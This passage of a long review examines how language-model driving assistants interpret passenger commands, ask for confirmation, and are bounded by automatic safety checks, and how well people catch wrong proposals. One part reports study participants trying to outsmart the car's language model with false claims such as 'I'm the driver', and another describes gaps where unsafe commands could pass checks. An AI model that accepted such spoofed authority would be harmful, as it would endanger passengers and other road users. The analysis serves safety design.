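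When a passenger speaks, Jev estimates the probability that her command is unsafe, meaning that it explicitly asks the car to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law. It also estimates whether the command has anything to do with driving, how aggressive a drive it calls for, and which manoeuvre it requests, if any. Ordinary code then decides what to do:

| Estimated probability that the command is unsafe | Response |
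|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Refuse |
| From 0.2 to just under 0.8 | Hold for clarification |
| Below 0.2 | Carry out, or ignore if the command is probably unrelated to driving |

Qu and colleagues tried this on 138 English and Chinese commands of their own, of which 23 were unsafe, 105 safe and 10 borderline. Jev-AD blocked all the unsafe commands and none of the safe ones. It held three of the borderline commands, including "Stay glued to the bumper of the car ahead so nobody cuts in", and refused none. Jev gave the same answers in all three runs and took 0.14 seconds per command. GPT-6-luna, a reasoning model that answered the same questions, took about 1.5 seconds per command, blocked 4.1% of the safe commands and changed 8.7% of its answers between runs.

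The system blocked all 23 unsafe commands, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 12%. "Blocked" includes refused and held commands, so the result doesn't show how many unsafe requests would have led to a question. The simulation treats held commands exactly like refused ones and doesn't carry them out. Nobody asks the passenger what she meant, so the experiment tests how the system sorts commands but not the clarification itself.

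The thresholds also respond to danger but not to uncertainty about what the passenger meant. "I'm feeling dizzy" contains no request to harm anyone, so it would presumably fall below 0.2 however poorly Jev understood it. Jev's estimate of aggressiveness can hide this uncertainty because it is a probability-weighted average over a scale from 0 ("stop") to 4 ("as fast as possible"). If Jev split its probability evenly between levels 1 and 3, it would report level 2, and the car would drive at a pace that neither reading called for. A designer could fix this by having the car ask the passenger when the probabilities are too spread out.

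In driving tests, a second component forecast where each manoeuvre would lead, and Jev chose among the manoeuvres. Jev-AD did what the passenger wanted in 93% of trials, which covered 24 commands, each tested in 20 scenes. A request to go faster or slower counted as achieved only if it changed the average speed by at least 2 metres per second. In most failures, the car sped up too little or slowed almost to a standstill. On the first ten scenes, giving the driving step the passenger's raw words instead of Jev's interpretation cut the success rate from 90% to 65%. Restating that interpretation would therefore have told the passenger something that affected the drive.

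### Asking with a known error rate

Qu and colleagues fixed the thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 before their tests, but no calculation connects them to a particular error rate. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that makes this connection by calculating a threshold from examples whose correct answers are known. Ren and colleagues applied it to robots in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). A language model rates several possible next steps, and the robot asks a person for help unless exactly one step passes the threshold.

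A car could use the method like this:

1. Collect n requests and label each with what the passenger really meant.
2. Have the model assign a probability to every reading on a fixed list, such as "drive faster", "drive more gently" and "stop". The score for each request is 1 minus the probability of the correct reading.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate ε. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
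4. For a new request, keep every reading with a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. Act if exactly one reading remains, and ask if there are several or none.

The guarantee is:

P(the correct reading is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε

With 99 labelled requests and an ε of 10%, q is the 90th score. If q is 0.85, the car keeps readings with a probability of at least 0.15. For "I'm feeling dizzy", the model gives 0.70 to a gentler ride, 0.22 to stopping and 0.08 to no change. Two readings remain, so the car asks the passenger which one she means. If the model gives 0.96 to a gentler ride for "Please take the bends more gently", only that reading remains and the car can act at once.

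This works if the new request comes from the same source as the 99 labelled ones, because its score is then equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90, in which case the car keeps the correct reading. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate for this to hold. A poor model only lowers the threshold, so more readings remain and the car asks more often.

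The guarantee depends on the new requests resembling the labelled ones. A threshold based on model-written commands, like those of Bi and colleagues, might fail for real passengers. Replacing the language model would also require a new threshold. The correct reading also has to be on the list, and the passenger has to answer the question correctly. The list should include "none of these" for cases where the correct reading is missing.

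Even when these conditions hold, the 10% is an average over all requests, so every error could fall on people who wanted to stop. The designer can prevent this by calculating a separate threshold for stop requests, but the smallest error rate that n examples can support is 1/(n + 1). The 11 stop requests in the taxi study could support 8.3% at best, and a rate of 1% would take 99 stop requests.

The 10% limit is also a share of all requests, including those the car asks about. If the car asked about 50 of 100 requests and misread 10 others, it would meet the limit but act wrongly on 10 of the 50 it handled without asking. A passenger would therefore be wrong to assume that the car is at least 90% certain whenever it doesn't ask. The limit also applies to each request separately. Over a trip with ten independent requests, a 10% error rate for each would give a 65% chance of at least one error,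 so a long-distance service might prefer to calibrate on whole trips.

For planner settings, the method suits a short menu much better than a free choice of weights. It can guarantee that the passenger meant "drive more gently". The guarantee would not cover the numbers the model chose to carry that out, because no single set of ratings is correct for a dizzy passenger.

### Ten seconds to merge

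Even a well-chosen question can come too late. A merge lasts only about ten seconds, so the car would have to ask before the ramp or wait until it had joined the motorway.

When the passenger has asked for the change, waiting for her to confirm it usually does little harm. Deciding whether to wait is harder when the system proposes new settings because the scene has changed. The passenger may not know what the question refers to, since she didn't ask for anything, and the old settings may no longer suit the road. If it has begun to rain heavily, waiting for her to agree delays the caution the car needs, and if she refused, the car would keep driving as if the road were dry.

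A reasonable rule would let the car become more cautious without the passenger's permission, as long as it tells her, but require her agreement before it becomes less cautious. The rule needs a tested definition of "more cautious", since softer braking could be comfortable or dangerous depending on the traffic. If the passenger never answered, the car would also gradually become slower, so extra caution added for a temporary condition, such as rain, should end when that condition does.

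For small changes, the car could act first and let the passenger object. Jev-AD does not confirm accepted commands, and when a simulated passenger changed her mind during the drive, the car's speed responded after a median of one second, which is faster than any spoken restatement. Acting first suits a request to slow down a little, but a misread request to speed up on a ramp could cause harm before the passenger had finished objecting.

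### What the driving rules require

UNECE's Regulation No 171 covers assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. It already addresses when a car must ask for confirmation, but only for manoeuvres, which are changes in the car's path that take it at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. These include lane changes but not changes to the planner's weights, such as a new steering weight.

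The regulation separates manoeuvres by who starts them. In a driver-initiated manoeuvre, the driver gives the order without a prompt from the system. In a driver-confirmed one, the system proposes and the driver agrees. In a system-initiated one, the car goes ahead after giving the driver enough notice to react.

A driver-confirmed manoeuvre comes closest to the Delft confirmation loop. The system must show its proposal visually, give the driver enough time to answer, and must not start the manoeuvre unless she confirms. After she confirms, it must still check that the way is clear and that the reason for the manoeuvre still exists. A similar check would be useful for planner settings. If the car proposed more caution because of dense traffic and the traffic cleared before the passenger answered, it should not make the change even if she said yes.

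The original 2024 text mostly contained placeholders for system-initiated manoeuvres, but it did call for the driver to be informed at least three seconds ahead where possible. That is enough time for a warning but hardly enough for a conversation. GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists amendments meant to permit system-initiated manoeuvres and let systems skip some reminders to hold the wheel. The United Nations (2025) notified countries that the amendments had become binding on 26 September 2025. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a later supplement removed references to system-initiated manoeuvres from the original version to avoid misinterpretation.

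A further series extends them beyond highways. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), during drafting China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's warned that the extensions could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The responsible committee still adopted the series in June 2026, together with a separate regulation for automated driving systems (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). The rules for manoeuvres are therefore moving towards notifying the driver instead of waiting for her consent.

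The 2024 text regulates two settings that resemble a planner's. A manufacturer may let the driver confirm or reject a change in the car's maximum speed before it takes effect, but does not have to. A passenger car can meet the requirement for the time gap to the car ahead by continuously displaying the current setting, or by telling the driver at the first activation of a trip if the gap is below two seconds. A Delft-style system could borrow the continuous display. A small label reading "brisk, up to 54" would remind people, without a further prompt, of a change they accepted half an hour ago.

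### The driver's attention

A driver who supervises the car has to keep watching the road while she considers a proposal. At speeds above 10 kilometres an hour, Regulation No 171 requires the system to warn her after at most five seconds of looking away and to step up the warning within another three. Looking at the instrument panel counts as looking away. The 60-word Delft description would take about 15 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so if she read it on the panel in one go, she would trigger both warnings before reaching the end. The car may not begin a driver-confirmed manoeuvre during such a warning, so reading the proposal could block the manoeuvre.

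Speech keeps her eyes free but still takes some of her attention. UNECE acknowledges in its introduction to the regulation that driver monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but can't directly assess whether her mind is on the road. A driver who looks straight ahead while working out what "sharper turns" might mean would pass as attentive. The Delft group, Braoui and colleagues, and Qu and colleagues did not measure how much attention their dialogues would take from a driver. The times in the first table cover only her listening and answering, not any time she needs to return her full attention to the traffic.

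That uncertainty is a reason to keep questions to a supervising driver short and to ask them on quiet stretches of road. The car could also offer a few presets before the trip, when she can compare them without watching the traffic.

### Who may say yes

The supervising driver should have the final say over any change to how her car drives, including one that a passenger requests. She remains responsible for the driving under Regulation No 171, and she needs to know what to expect. If a passenger gets the car to brake later, the driver may wrongly think it hasn't noticed the traffic ahead, or she may wait too long before stepping in.

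A robotaxi passenger does not supervise the drive and may be asleep or looking at her phone. Her approval is evidence of what kind of ride she wants, but not much evidence that the ride is safe on this road. She also can't consent on behalf of cyclists and other drivers. She can choose among driving styles that the operator has already found acceptable, but her agreement shouldn't make an unacceptable one available.

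In *Exploring Passenger-Automated Vehicle Negotiation Utilizing Large Language Models for Natural Interaction*, Stampf, Colley and colleagues (2024) put 14 people under time pressure in a virtual-reality car that kept to the speed limit. The participants preferred a conversation that adapted to them over fixed warnings, but they often tried to outsmart the language model. A car that accepted "I'm the driver" or "everyone here agrees" as proof would be easy to fool, so the car has to establish who is speaking by other means.

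For each command in their benchmark, Afroze and colleagues tell the model the speaker's role (driver, passenger, child or unknown), whether the system has authenticated the speaker, and whether the voice might be a recording. A real car would have to infer these from microphones, seat sensors or an account. The published results are broken down by type of decision but not by type of speaker, so they don't show how well a model handles a child's request.

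Requests from children need their own rules. A child might say "go faster" for fun and then confirm it, so an adult should approve such a request. But a child who feels sick should be able to get a gentler ride without waiting for a parent. If a child shouts "stop", the car could start looking for a safe place to pull over while it checks with an adult, since the child may have noticed something nobody else has.

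Adults sharing a car can disagree as well. Stampf and colleagues also surveyed 50 people about conflicts between drivers and passengers in ordinary cars and identified 157. Most came from different views of the risk and involved speed, following distance, braking or overtaking, which planner settings also control. Passengers often tried to negotiate, while drivers were about equally likely to accept, refuse or negotiate.

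A robotaxi has no driver to settle disagreements between passengers. Jev-AD replaces the active command whenever someone makes a new one, so if passengers disagreed, the latest request would take effect. The Delft system keeps all remarks in one conversation but does not identify the speakers to the language model. If the dizzy passenger asked for gentle turns and her companion then said "I'm feeling better now, you can drive normally", the model could wrongly infer that she had recovered.

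A simple rule for shared rides would let any adult ask for a gentler drive within tested limits but require everyone's agreement for a faster one. This favours a passenger who feels ill over one who is late, which seems fair because the ill passenger may be sick in the car, while the late one loses only a few minutes. If someone asked for a faster drive while another passenger was asleep, the car would keep its current speed.

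## Automatic checks that work alongside the person

Some checks must apply regardless of what the passenger has confirmed. Software can run them inside the planner's cost function, when the language model submits a proposal, or while the car is moving. A later check can use more information about the traffic but leaves the car less time to react.

### A penalty the language model cannot change

The Delft planner's risk term has a soft part, whose weight the language model can change, and a hard part, the large fixed penalty for a collision probability above 5%. With the expert's collision weight of 100, a 4% risk adds a penalty of 4 points, which the planner may accept to save time. A 6% risk adds 6 points plus the large fixed penalty, so almost any trajectory below the threshold has a lower total penalty.

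This keeps a hurried passenger from accepting a 10% chance of a crash to go faster, as long as the planner has found a safer trajectory. If every sample has the same penalty, the penalty cancels out when the planner subtracts the lowest total, ρ, to calculate the shares. The remaining terms, including speed, then determine which dangerous plan counts most. A true constraint would instead leave the planner with no valid plan, and the car would have to switch to an emergency manoeuvre.

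The threshold also applies to each moment separately. A trajectory with a 4% risk at each of ten moments never triggers the penalty, although its overall risk would be 34% if those risks were independent. The planner scores the samples but not the averaged plan it carries out. The probability also depends on predictions of where other vehicles will go, so a bad prediction can put a dangerous trajectory's estimated risk below 5%. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues write that their framework ensures real-time safety, but they also name safety filters as a future extension.

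The settings also need automatic limits. The Delft paper describes no safeguard against a collision rating of 0, which the prompt allows, or against six ratings of 0, which would make the conversion formula divide by zero. Software could easily reject both cases, but excluding 0 is not enough. If the model rated collision risk 1 and everything else 10, the collision weight would fall to 12 and the speed weight would rise to 2.6. The planner would then accept an extra 5 percentage points of collision risk to cut the speed penalty by 0.23, whereas under the expert's settings the cut would have to be 2.3.

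A minimum ratio of collision weight to speed weight would prevent this. The minimum could be no higher than 25 if all the published requests are to be allowed, so the settings that led to the ramp-merge collision, with a ratio of 32, would still pass. Such limits can reject absurd combinations of weights, but they can't show whether a plausible combination suits the road.

### Checks on a proposal

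Talk2Drive, the Purdue system that ran on a full-size car, checks the code its language model generates before executing it (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024, *LLM4AD*). Software first checks that the code has a valid format, then that parameters such as the target speed are feasible and within predefined safety bounds. For example, the system doesn't execute code that tells a car in the leftmost lane to move left. The language model takes one to two seconds to respond, so it only adjusts parameters, and ordinary driving software controls the car.

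These checks can pass a command that leads to a close encounter, because bounds on speed and steering parameters do not measure the gap to an oncoming car. In the intersection tests, some commands called for a left turn without yielding. The time to collision in these turns averaged between 0.89 and 1.04 seconds, below Cui and colleagues' safety threshold of 1.5 seconds. Human drivers were also below the threshold, at 1.14 seconds. As another safeguard, a person always sat in the driver's seat during the tests, ready to take over.

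*Autoware.Flex* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter method and ignores every instruction that does not match a rule prepared in advance. A language model turns each instruction into a short record naming one parameter of the Autoware driving software and its new value. The matching rule sets conditions on whether the car is moving, its speed and what it has detected. For instance, an instruction to use the leftmost lane takes effect only if the car is travelling below 5 metres per second (18 kilometres an hour) and has detected no obstacle. If the conditions don't hold, the software keeps testing them for ten seconds and drops the instruction if they still don't hold. Each accepted change also has a timer, and the system restores the original parameters when it runs out.

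One simulated test shows how much still depends on the passenger. A traffic light was stuck on red, and the user told the car to ignore it. The rule required the car to be stationary and to have detected a traffic light. Both conditions also hold at a working red light, so an impatient passenger could pass the same check. The scenario assumed that a police officer was waving cars through, but the simulator could not show one. Song and colleagues say that the user takes on responsibility for safety in such cases, but this does little to protect drivers who have a green light.

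The system also makes translation errors. It translated 87% of 200 test inputs completely correctly and was weakest at choosing the parameter's value. In a test with a real vehicle, the instruction "Keep a larger distance from him" led the system to raise the stopping distance to a pedestrian from 1 metre to 3 metres. If the model had written 0.3 instead, the published conditions (a slow-moving car and a detected obstacle) would still have been met. The rule would need a separate limit on the value to catch that mistake.

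### Checking for a safe way through

Checks on settings and proposals can't anticipate every traffic situation. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, instead check each driving action against the surrounding traffic just before the car carries it out. They use reachability analysis, which calculates all the positions and speeds the car could reach over the next few seconds:

1. The language model reads a description of the scene and the passenger's command, then ranks three actions, such as "accelerate and stay in lane".
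2. Software predicts the space that other vehicles may occupy at each moment.
3. Starting with the top-ranked action, it calculates which states the car can reach while performing the action and staying out of that space.
4. If no reachable state remains at some moment, the software rejects the action and tries the next one.
5. If all three fail, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory, which the system calculates in parallel.

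The software can also include formal versions of traffic rules and reject actions that would break them. Calculating the reachable set takes about 0.03 seconds on average, compared with 5.6 seconds for GPT-4o to suggest the actions. The calculation deliberately overestimates what the car can reach, so an empty set proves that an action won't work, but a non-empty set does not strictly prove that it will. This is one reason the fail-safe trajectory matters.

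The result depends heavily on step 2, where the software can either predict the single most likely path for each vehicle or reserve all the space the vehicle could reach under assumed limits on its behaviour. Lin and colleagues compared both methods with DiLu, the earlier system whose language model chooses actions without this check. The table shows the results on a simulated four-lane highway in dense traffic. Distances include only runs without a collision.

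| System | Runs without a collision | Average distance | Time under fail-safe control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 16 of 30 | 95 m | |
| SanDRA, most likely paths | 22 of 30 | 94 m | 7% |
| SanDRA, all possible paths | 30 of 30 | 89 m | 7% |
| SanDRA, all possible paths plus traffic rules | 30 of 30 | 70 m | 27% |

In lighter traffic, the version of SanDRA that used other drivers' most likely paths completed 25 of 30 runs, compared with DiLu's 28. The difference could be chance, but the result doesn't support trusting a check that assumes everyone will drive as expected. The versions that allowed for all possible paths had no collisions in any of the three traffic settings. Each setting used only ten different scenes, repeated three times, so the mathematical argument is stronger support for these versions than the collision count.

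The traffic rules made the car more cautious, but it covered considerably less distance. Most scenes began with the car too close to the one in front, so it had to brake hard to restore a legal gap. It then accelerated more often to make up the lost distance.

### A safety certificate for slippery roads

A calculation of where the car can go is only as good as its assumption about how well the car can brake and steer. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, deal with roads whose grip the car does not know in advance. Their controller estimates the friction between tyres and road, then calculates Ψ, the probability that the car will stay within a defined safe region for a set period. It permits only control actions that satisfy this condition:

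(expected Ψ at the next step − Ψ now) / Δt ≥ −a·(Ψ now − target)

Here Δt is the time step and a is a number between 0 and 1. The safety probability Ψ may fall only in proportion to how far it is above the target. Suppose the target is 90%, Ψ is 96%, a is 1 and a step lasts 0.2 seconds. The expected probability may then fall by at most 0.06 × 0.2, or 1.2 percentage points. If Ψ is already below 90%, the next action has to raise it.

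Wang and colleagues prove that if Ψ starts above the target and every action meets the condition, the expected value of Ψ stays at or above the target. The expected value is an average over possible drives, so Ψ can still fall below the target on an individual drive. The proof doesn't apply if Ψ starts below the target. The researchers tried 108 combinations of road conditions, estimates and lane tolerances in simulated lane-keeping, and classed 37 as feasible. In the other 71, none of the three controllers they compared reached a 30% probability of safety.

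The passenger's words affect this system in two ways. A language model uses them to set the starting estimate of friction, which matters if she wrongly says that the road is dry. The controller corrects the estimate as measurements arrive:

new estimate = (m·old estimate + u·measurement) / (m + u)

Here m is the variance of the measurement error and u is the variance of the current estimate, which shrinks with each update. Suppose the starting friction estimate is 0.9, typical of a dry road, and each measurement is 0.35, typical of ice. If the estimate and the measurements are equally uncertain, one measurement lowers the estimate halfway, to 0.625. With the standard deviations used in the tests, 0.05 for the starting estimate and 0.3 for the measurements, the same change takes 36 measurements, or about 7 seconds at one per step. A wrong estimate therefore takes much longer to correct when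 its starting uncertainty is low. Until the estimate improves, the certificate's protection is based on the wrong friction value.

In simulations with no other traffic, users wrongly said that an icy road was dry. The final estimates were still close to the truth with all three language models shown in the main results. The car stayed within 3 metres of the lane centre 94% to 100% of the time on the first run and 100% of the time on the next.

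The language model also helps define the safe region. One sample request is "Allow wider lane deviation for faster maneuvers." If the model responds by widening the region, the certificate still holds, but it guarantees only that the car stays within the wider region. Wang and colleagues tested the controller with allowed deviations of 3, 5 or 10 metres, and a car 10 metres from the centre of an ordinary lane is outside that lane. A designer should therefore set an outer limit on the safe region that neither the passenger nor the language model can change.

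### Two-second forecasts

Jev-AD, the system that sorts passengers' commands by how dangerous they seem, also forecasts the consequences of each manoeuvre it could choose. A small language model, trained on simulated driving, predicts how nearby vehicles will move over the next two seconds. Ordinary code turns the prediction into a short statement for Jev. The code labels a manoeuvre a danger if the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, and a collision if the predicted paths meet.

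Qu and colleagues compared this with a version in which Jev saw only a description of the scene. They also tried a simple forecast, which assumed that other human-driven vehicles keep their speed and heading, and an idealised forecast that copied the simulator. Each figure is the collision rate over 500 trials, where a trial is one car in one run.

| Information given to Jev | Simulated merging | Replayed recordings of real traffic |
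|---|---|---|
| Scene description only | 26.0% | 48.2% |
| Constant-velocity forecast | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Learned forecast | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Copy of the simulator | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from having a forecast at all. The learned and constant-velocity forecasts differed by only two collisions in simulated merging, and the constant-velocity forecast did slightly better with replayed traffic.

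The learned forecast was more useful than the constant-velocity one when a passenger wanted to stop. A constant-velocity forecast assumes that the car behind won't slow down, so a check that uses it often predicts a rear-end collision when the passenger's car brakes. These false alarms can delay the stop. In the merging test, the car completed all 100 stop requests with the learned forecast and 90 with the constant-velocity one. In replayed traffic, it took an average of 1.8 seconds to stop with the learned forecast and 3.4 seconds with the constant-velocity one.

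Jev receives the forecasts but can choose against them. Its instructions forbid choosing a manoeuvre labelled as a danger or a collision when a safe one exists, and it complied in 98.7% of such decisions in the merging test. A hard filter would have enforced this rule every time, but it would have changed the choice behind only one of the 12 collisions. In eight others, the car was trapped near the end of the ramp and every option had looked dangerous for several steps. A longer forecast might have helped the car avoid getting stuck.

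### What the guarantees assume

The checks on the car's behaviour depend on different assumptions about other drivers and the road.

| Check | Other drivers | Road grip |
|---|---|---|
| Delft penalty | Move roughly as the prediction model expects | No separate term in the cost function |
| SanDRA with all possible paths | Stay within assumed physical limits and traffic rules | Fixed limit on braking |
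| Safety certificate | Absent from the tests | Estimated during the drive |
| Jev-AD's learned forecast | React much as in the training data | Vehicle model without tyre slip |

SanDRA's proof covers a driver who suddenly brakes hard, but not one whose behaviour falls outside its assumptions. Jev-AD has no comparable proof. Its forecasts still worked when Qu and colleagues made the simulated drivers more aggressive, with collision rates between 1.8% and 3.0%, but the forecasting model cannot detect when a situation is unlike its training data.

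Fixed assumptions about grip can fail badly in winter. SanDRA's tests used a reaction time of 0.4 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared. With those values, a car travelling at 15 metres per second stops in about 25 metres. If ice halves its braking, it needs about 44 metres. SanDRA tells the language model about the weather, but its safety calculation used the same braking limit throughout the tests. A designer could replace that limit with a friction estimate like the one in the safety certificate.

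All of these checks also require the positions of the other vehicles, which Jev-AD took directly from the simulator or the recordings. A real car relies on sensors, and a vehicle the sensors miss won't appear in the forecast.

### "Drive faster" in heavy traffic

Automatic checks can judge whether a change is acceptable, but only the passenger can say whether she wanted it. Suppose she asks to go faster in a queue moving at 5 metres per second, with 5 metres between cars. SanDRA's traffic rules include a minimum safe distance:

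d = v²/(2b) − v_lead²/(2b_lead) + v·t

Here v and v_lead are the speeds of her car and the one ahead, b and b_lead are their strongest braking, and t is her car's reaction time. With SanDRA's values for her car and an assumed braking of 8 metres per second squared for the car ahead, the required gap is 2.5 metres at the current speed. If her car sped up to 8 metres per second, it would need 7 metres. The check would therefore reject that speed even if the language model had understood her correctly and she had confirmed the change.

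If the model misread her request and proposed a gentler ride, the new settings could pass every check in this section, and the car would be safe but slower than she wanted. Calculating braking distances would not reveal this error, but she could catch it by listening to the restatement.

Lin and colleagues tested the command "drive faster" on a car approaching a junction with traffic lights. GPT-4o's first two suggestions were to accelerate into the right-hand lane and to move there at a steady speed. The check predicted a collision for both and rejected them. The third suggestion, slowing down in the current lane, avoided a collision but could not satisfy all the traffic rules, so the system chose the fail-safe trajectory and stopped the car.

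A passenger who asks to go faster and then feels the car stop may well think it has misunderstood her. She might repeat the request more forcefully, even though the language model interpreted it correctly. The car should tell her that it understood but can't safely speed up. It should also run the checks it can before asking her to confirm, so that the restatement describes what she will get: "I'll aim for 54 where there's room, but this queue is doing 18." It would still have to check its movements after she agreed, because the traffic will change.

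The division is less clear when the passenger knows something the car does not. She may see an officer waving traffic through a red light, or notice that a lane is closed ahead. Her remark is then evidence about the road as well as a statement of what she wants. The car should look again when she says this, but switching off a check on her word alone would be risky.

A change can also be acceptable and correctly understood but turn out useless. In heavy traffic, a planner with a higher target speed may keep closing the gap to the car ahead until a safety check makes it brake. The passenger would get a rougher ride and arrive no sooner. Software can count how often the check intervenes, but the passenger has to decide whether the faster setting is still worth having. The car could therefore offer to suspend the setting until the road clears.

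## Whether people notice a wrong proposal

A confirmation loop works only if the passenger rejects the language model's proposal when it doesn't match what she meant. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues and Braoui and colleagues both built such loops, but neither group measured how often passengers reject a wrong proposal. The evidence here therefore comes mainly from people checking rules for a simulated robot, reports from drones, plans for errands, and commands in software projects.

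### Four scripted refusals

The Delft team tested its loop in four exchanges and scripted the user's side of each, mostly by putting "No" in front of requests from another experiment in the same study. The revised settings were close to those from two successive requests, so the model responded in much the same way whether it received the sentence as a correction or as a new request.

The scripted user refuses all four proposals, but none of her objections corrects a misunderstanding. For example, a gentler ride is a reasonable proposal for someone who has just complained of dizziness, and her reply, "No, I'm feeling better now," only reports a change in her condition. Because all four proposals are reasonable, the script does not test whether a user would notice a wrong one.

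Martinez-Baselga and colleagues nevertheless write that the loop prevents unintended settings from taking effect and increases the user's trust. The first claim holds only if users spot the unintended settings, and checking the second would require asking users. Braoui and colleagues call the taxi's confirmed command "user-verified", but their test on 33 requests measured only whether the model picked the right command. They don't report putting the questions to any passengers. In the one wrong question, the model offered careful driving to somebody who had asked to stop. That question would be well suited to testing whether people notice a wrong proposal.

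### Two rates to measure

Such a test has to measure two things. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong proposals that people reject. The false-rejection rate, f, is the share of right proposals that they reject. What the loop achieves also depends on e, the share of proposals that are wrong:

errors that pass = e·(1 − d)

justified share of rejections = e·d / (e·d + (1 − e)·f)

Suppose 3% of proposals are wrong, which is about the taxi model's one in 33. Suppose also that passengers catch half of the wrong ones and reject 5% of the right ones. These last two rates are invented. Out of 2,000 proposals:

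| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 60 wrong proposals | 30 | 30 |
| 1,940 right proposals | 97 | 1,843 |

Confirmation halves the errors that reach the planner, from 3% of proposals to 1.5%. But passengers also reject 97 correct proposals, so only 30 of their 127 rejections, about a quarter, are justified. If a better model cut the wrong proposals to 0.5% and passengers behaved as before, fewer than one rejection in 20 would be justified. The car should therefore not treat a rejection as proof that the proposal was wrong.

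The approval rate alone shows very little about whether people notice wrong proposals. The passengers in the table accept 94% of proposals. People who refused 6% at random would have the same approval rate, but 3% of the changes they accepted would be wrong, the same share as if nobody had asked them. Approval is evidence that a change is right only when d is higher than f.

Measuring d is hard because real errors are rare. At an error rate of 3%, collecting 100 wrong proposals would take more than 3,000 proposals, so researchers plant errors instead. But planting many errors may make participants more watchful than passengers in a reliable car would be. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found people made more errors of automation bias when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Automation bias is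 the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance warrants.

The opposite error, algorithm aversion, can be just as harmful. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988. The crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

### Rules that let the robot lose

In *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), 62 people checked rules for autonomous agents playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules, written in signal temporal logic, limited how the blue team could move. Participants saw the starting positions and a set of rules, then decided whether blue would win under every plan that obeyed the rules. They could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could satisfy them, or that they allowed a plan in which blue lost.

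Each participant judged 30 cases, and the average score was 45%. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%. Half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

People said yes more often than no when the rules were valid, and also, wrongly, when the rules allowed blue to lose. The difference was large in both cases. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. They found similar results when they reanalysed another team's data on students and researchers who had experience with a related logic, so lack of training cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest that people may have looked for a single winning plan and stopped when they found it. A passenger could do the same with "quicker lane changes" if she pictured an empty motorway and approved without considering heavy rain.

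The researchers showed some of the rules as formulas, some as decision trees and some in English. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Translating a planner's settings correctly into everyday words may therefore make checking them more pleasant without making errors easier to find.

Participants were also nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Among the 13 who knew formal methods well, confidence was high and did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. If a car asked drivers "Are you sure?", their replies would probably do little to show whether their first answer was right.

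The task was much harder than checking one plain sentence, because the English versions kept the nested structure of the logic and a correct answer required thinking about every plan the rules allowed. A passenger who hears "You want me to drive more carefully, is this correct?" only has to remember what she said. The study is more relevant to judging a description of future driving, which also requires her to imagine situations she cannot see.

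### Understanding the message and missing the mistake

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) used five recordings of simulated drone missions, each about 90 seconds long. The screen showed a map, video from the drones, and messages explaining what the drones were doing and why. The researchers analysed answers from 78 crowd workers, who watched one recording each, and from seven people with drone experience, who watched all five.

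In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. Workers who saw this answered 23% of the questions about the mission correctly. A different group, who watched a drone detect mist correctly and fly lower and more slowly, answered 62.5% correctly. The questions covered the conditions, changes in speed and altitude, and whether the drone had acted appropriately, so the 23% measures the workers' awareness of the mission, not the share of them who noticed the mistake.

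In the first group, 87.5% understood the drone's message and knew what it was doing, but they were much worse at recognising that the message was wrong. This matters when testing a car's restatements, because a passenger may be able to repeat "I'll turn more gently" without having noticed that she asked for something else. Expertise gave only limited protection against this mistake, as five of the seven experienced participants also believed that the drone had found a person.

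Agrawal and Cleland-Huang blame automation bias and conclude that the explanations made it worse. Their design can't establish that the explanations had this effect, because every recording included one. Poor visibility may also have contributed, since ten comments about the false detection mentioned difficulty recognising objects in the video. The recordings also differed in more than whether the drone was right, and on average only about 16 workers watched each one.

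These viewers had more to follow at once than a passenger would, but they had the advantage of seeing video that contradicted the message. A passenger who hears a wrong description of how the car will drive has no such evidence until the car starts driving that way.

Other research has not established how common the bias is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews tests of systems that help people analyse data. People accepted recommendations over their own judgement in some of the studies, but showed little or no sign of this in others. Results were mixed even for specialists who received a single suggestion to accept or reject, which is the form a car's proposal takes.

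Training is one possible reason for the differences. Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at the US Military Academy identify a target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and then let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 comparable members of the public who had done the same task. The researchers can't prove that military training caused the difference, and taxi passengers don't get such training.

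### Plans that look right

A plan written by a language model is closer to a car's proposal because it describes in ordinary words what a system is about to do. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked on six simulated errands with an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan for each errand and then carried it out. Three of the plans were correct and three had flaws. Before each plan ran, participants said whether they trusted it to produce the correct outcome.

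The table shows results for the group of 63 people who could neither edit the plans nor intervene while the assistant carried them out. The distrust figures are calculated from the published scores.

| Errand | Plan | People who distrusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 21% | 78% |
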